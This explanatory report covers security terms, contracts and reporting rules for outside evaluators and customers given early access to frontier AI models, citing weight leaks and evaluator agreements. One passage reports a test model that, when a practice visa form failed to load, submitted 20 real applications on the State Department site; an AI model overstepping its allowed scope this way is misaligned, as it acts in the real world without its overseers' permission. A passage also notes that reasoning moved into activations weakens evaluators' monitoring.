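The published disagreements have been about information, not about evaluators asking to take the weights away. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear that findings could leak trade secrets. Facts that a company regards as intellectual property can also matter to an assessment of its model's risks. For instance, if a developer redesigned a model to reason more in its activations and less in text, the new design would be a valuable secret, but it would also make the written reasoning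 that METR and Apollo rely on less informative. Anthropic says it generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That leaves the decision with Anthropic, and an evaluator who doesn't know the design has changed may not think to ask.

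## What security terms bind those who get early access?

Private contracts set most of the security terms for early access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They described access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent across agreements.

### What is public about the contracts

Evaluators have disclosed more about their terms than customers have. METR, for example, accepted a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol and let OpenAI approve its write-up. In a 2025 account of its external testing, OpenAI said that its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

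These disclosures mainly concern publication and reveal little about whether an evaluator must use hardware keys, how quickly it must report a stolen laptop, or how long it may keep transcripts. A promise not to disclose something doesn't oblige anyone to guard it well unless the agreement also sets a standard of care.

Non-disclosure agreements can still help a developer protect its weights in court. American trade secret law covers only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a developer that gave outsiders access without an agreement would have a weaker case against a thief. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He allegedly took information about the hardware and software behind Google's AI data centres.

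Charnock and colleagues also list engagement letters, which set out the work an evaluator will do, and rules of engagement, which set out what the evaluator may do to the system during that work. Rules of engagement should settle questions such as whether a test environment should have an internet connection, the point on which Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other.

Contracts with early-access customers are more secret. Anthropic has not listed the security requirements for joining Project Glasswing, so outsiders can't tell whether a power company, for example, had to limit how many staff had logins or let Anthropic inspect its systems. The terms for government testers are also unclear.

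### The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend

Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed public list of terms that early-access contracts could contain. They assume that a developer gives access deliberately, under a contract or memorandum, and that some of the risk comes from mistakes on either side. The table summarizes their list.

| Danger | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
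|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves for weights, environments that block export | Session logs, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Data destruction, intellectual property clauses |
| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Endpoints limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs for distillation, non-compete clauses |
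| Jailbreaks | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Security training | Incident notification |
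| Stolen credentials | Multifactor login, hardware keys, minimum permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notice, security assessment before access |
| Access that outlasts the work | Automatic expiry | Offboarding checklists | End dates, searches for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control. The developer and the party given access share the contractual controls and all the procedural ones except the control against reconstruction. The developer handles that one alone, presumably because only the developer sees all the queries.

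The list is for evaluators of closed models, but most of it would also suit business customers and contractors. Most of the known leaks involved customers or contractors, and they can serve as a rough test of the list.

A no-export environment, like the one the US senators asked Meta about, would probably have prevented the LLaMA leak, because researchers could not have downloaded the weights and posted them. But Meta would have had to build and pay for the environment, and researchers would have had less freedom to alter the model.

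Hardware keys and expiring credentials would have been less effective against the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview. A hardware key is a small device the user needs to log in, so a thief can't get in with only a copied password. But one member of the group reportedly had access through his job at a contractor, so he could have logged in with his own key and passed on the model's answers. Minimum permissions would have been more useful if his login was meant only for older models.

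Expiry matters more when someone steals a credential without the owner's help. If an evaluator has access for 20 business days, a thief who steals a key that lasts for the whole test can use it for up to 28 calendar days. If the evaluator has to renew the key every morning with a hardware device, the thief can use it for a day at most, however long the test lasts.

Short-lived access tokens don't help much if a thief can keep renewing them. In the 2025 theft of access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, the attackers also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones run out. According to Salesloft, the attackers were looking for further credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. A developer can apply the same expiry rule to refresh tokens, or tie them to a particular machine.

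Reviewing session logs is a procedural control that could have exposed the Mythos intruders before journalists did. The contractor's account would have been sending requests at odd hours, from unfamiliar places or for unusual purposes such as building simple websites. Anthropic had the traffic data and the contractor knew which of its staff were supposed to be working, which is a good reason for them to review the logs jointly. However, each may then assume that the other is doing it.

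Vetting would probably not have stopped the Miqu leak. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's "over-enthusiastic employee", who may have had none of the debts, criminal records or foreign ties that background checks look for. Session logs wouldn't have helped either, because the model was running on the customer's machines. The customer would have needed its own logs of who copied the file.

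Offboarding means closing accounts and shared folders when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues cite a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open in 2025 as their example of access that outlasts the work. But they also call it a misconfiguration, and if the project was still running, an offboarding checklist would not have applied. A regular scan for publicly accessible files would have been more reliable, and the contractor was best placed to run it.

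A breach notice clause requires a recipient to tell the developer about a security breach. Anthropic appears to have learned of the Mythos intrusion from the press after two weeks. A notice clause would have shortened that delay only if the contractor knew about the intrusion, so it needs to be backed by monitoring. The clause also has to cover subcontractors. Otherwise, a bank could promise notice within 24 hours while its software supplier has made no such promise.

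A data destruction clause gives a developer grounds for a claim if a former customer keeps a copy. But Mistral could not have retrieved Miqu once the file was on Hugging Face, whatever the terms of its contract. A claim for damages might also recover little, because a small evaluator could never pay what a frontier model is worth. The risk of harming its reputation and losing future access probably deters such an evaluator more than the risk of a lawsuit.

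The ban on logging outputs for distillation is the hardest of these terms to enforce. Another contract clause would not deter a company willing to distil a model as an ordinary customer, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing. The ban would have more effect on an honest but careless evaluator.

Deleting data can also hinder a leak investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If an evaluator deletes its transcripts on schedule and a leak is discovered a month later, part of the evidence is gone. One solution is for the evaluator to delete its copies while the developer keeps the access logs, but not the test content, for about a year.

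### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and Hurel and colleagues explain that it requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate dangerous capabilities, run adversarial tests and assess risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

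Signatories agree to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Apart from the guideline of 20 business days, the access terms are vague enough that a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether they cover token probabilities.

The Code also commits signatories to protecting "unreleased model parameters". These are weights the developer has not published, so the protection continues after a closed model goes on sale. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict and review which people and software can access them. They run background checks on staff and contractors who could get read or write access.

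These clauses would place heavy demands on a developer that delivered weights. It would have to add the recipient's machines to the register, and the background checks would cover the recipient's administrators, assuming the Code's term "contractors" includes them. An evaluator who has only a login to an endpoint can't read the weights, so the background checks probably don't apply. The protection of that login then depends mostly on the private contract.

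The two sets of commitments conflict less than one might expect. Twenty days of hosted access meets the time requirement without moving the weights. Even tests of a model's internals can satisfy both if the evaluator's code runs on the developer's servers.

### Voluntary standards for evaluators

Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". What counts as sufficient would therefore differ between a bioweapons evaluation and a deception evaluation. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1, like the EU Code, does not specify concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A developer that offers only an endpoint can claim to meet the standard, and the evaluator has to argue from its own methods that this isn't enough.

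The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. Hurel and colleagues draw three purposes from it. Assessments can confirm that a developer's own evaluations are sound, test its safety claims with independent methods, and add to the developer's capacity. These purposes help the parties decide how much access to agree on, but not how an evaluator should store a key. Confirming a result may need only the developer's data and a few reruns, while independent methods may need a version without safeguards.

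Developers also publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks mainly bind the developer. For instance, the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required the company to document how a model's protections would hold in a partner's environment. That requirement would affect a partner only through its contract.

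OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, checks the identity of security researchers before letting them use more permissive versions of the company's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the programme covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help groups that test for biological dangers or deception.

### Must American developers report a leak?

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces their full statement, which describes notification as "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

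The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but went to the real site when the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

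The statement's legal force is doubtful. It cites no statute or regulation, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what penalties a company would face for failing to report. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, pointed to the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that the law did not already require such reporting.

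Even so, companies can't safely ignore it. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that the task force plans to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing criminal and civil law. It also reports doubts among legal experts, because product liability and anti-hacking laws weren't written with AI models in mind. Those doubts apply mostly to harm done by a model acting on its own, since a person who steals weights is a much more familiar kind of defendant.

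Officials have since worked on the details, but mostly through voluntary measures. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices, also voluntary, for preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

By November the task force was proposing legal protection for companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language article relaying Bloomberg and based on an unnamed official, reports that officials urged government agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI developers would report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, based on an official statement about the same meeting, mentions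 legal protection only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. If both are right, the proposal covers the developer whose model leaks and many of the customers who might leak it.

Such promises matter because a company that reports a breach gives evidence against itself. The existing legal protection for sharing cyber threat information comes from a 2015 law that was due to expire in December 2026.

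The October statement also leaves a gap around early access because it addresses only developers. A bank that loses a login to an unreleased model, or an evaluator that loses its transcripts, has no duty under it. The developer has to learn of the loss through its contract with them before it can tell anyone. The White House accord, which Crowell & Moring describes as a single page of voluntary commitments, does not fill the gap.

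California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. As the legislature passed it, the law counts weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a leak like LLaMA's or Miqu's would not have qualified. The EU Code is stricter on this point, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

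### Do strict terms shut out small evaluators?

Strict security terms take up a larger share of staff time at a small evaluator than at a large one. Hurel and colleagues propose that every evaluator pass a security assessment before it gets access. Suppose, as an invented example, that each developer requires its own annual assessment and that each assessment takes 15 days of staff time. An evaluator that works with four developers would spend 60 days a year on assessments, about a quarter of one employee's working time. That would be noticeable in a group of ten but not in a large consultancy.

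Some evaluators might give up, and the field would shrink to a few organisations that developers already know. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They quote earlier researchers who warned that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research", and they cite a British government paper from September 2025 that found evaluators were struggling to get the information they need.

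Shared standards are the best way to reduce this burden. If the four developers accepted the same assessment, the evaluator would spend 15 days instead of 60. A common standard would also shorten contract negotiations. Hurel and colleagues add that the rules in different countries should be compatible, so that evaluators working across borders don't face contradictory requirements.

Hosted access also leaves the developer to pay for the expensive controls, such as isolated servers and monitoring. The evaluator mainly needs hardware keys, a secure place for its transcripts and somebody to close old accounts. An evaluator that received the weights would need far more, including the large security team that RAND expects at its third security level. Small evaluators therefore have their own reason to prefer hosted access, provided it is deep enough for their tests.

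Hurel and colleagues recommend "IP non-compete clauses" among the controls against reconstruction, without explaining how far they should go. If such a clause barred evaluators from working for rival developers, it could do real damage. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have each tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the most experienced evaluators would be the first to lose work. A narrower clause, forbidding evaluators to use one company's secrets in work for another, would protect the developer nearly as well. Anthropic keeps its embedded METR staff apart from the rest of the organisation for the same purpose.

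A developer has good reason to require testers to keep a working jailbreak or the layout of its servers out of a public report. But a developer that can approve reports before publication can also delay or soften findings that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether it was protecting security or its reputation.

Some contracts already let a developer remove secrets from an evaluator's report without controlling its conclusions. Anthropic can redact METR's reports but can't veto its findings. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, however, still need approval to publish. If Anthropic knows less about how these evaluators handle secrets, that would justify checking their reports more closely for secrets, but not vetoing their conclusions.

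The duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours raises a similar problem, because the report goes to the developer, which may be days from a profitable launch. Hurel and colleagues pair the duty with legal protection for good-faith research, which would shield an evaluator from a lawsuit over how it found the danger. Their list does not include a right to tell a government as well, and a non-disclosure agreement might forbid it. A short exception allowing evaluators to report to official testing bodies would fix this at little risk to the weights, since those bodies often have access to the same model.
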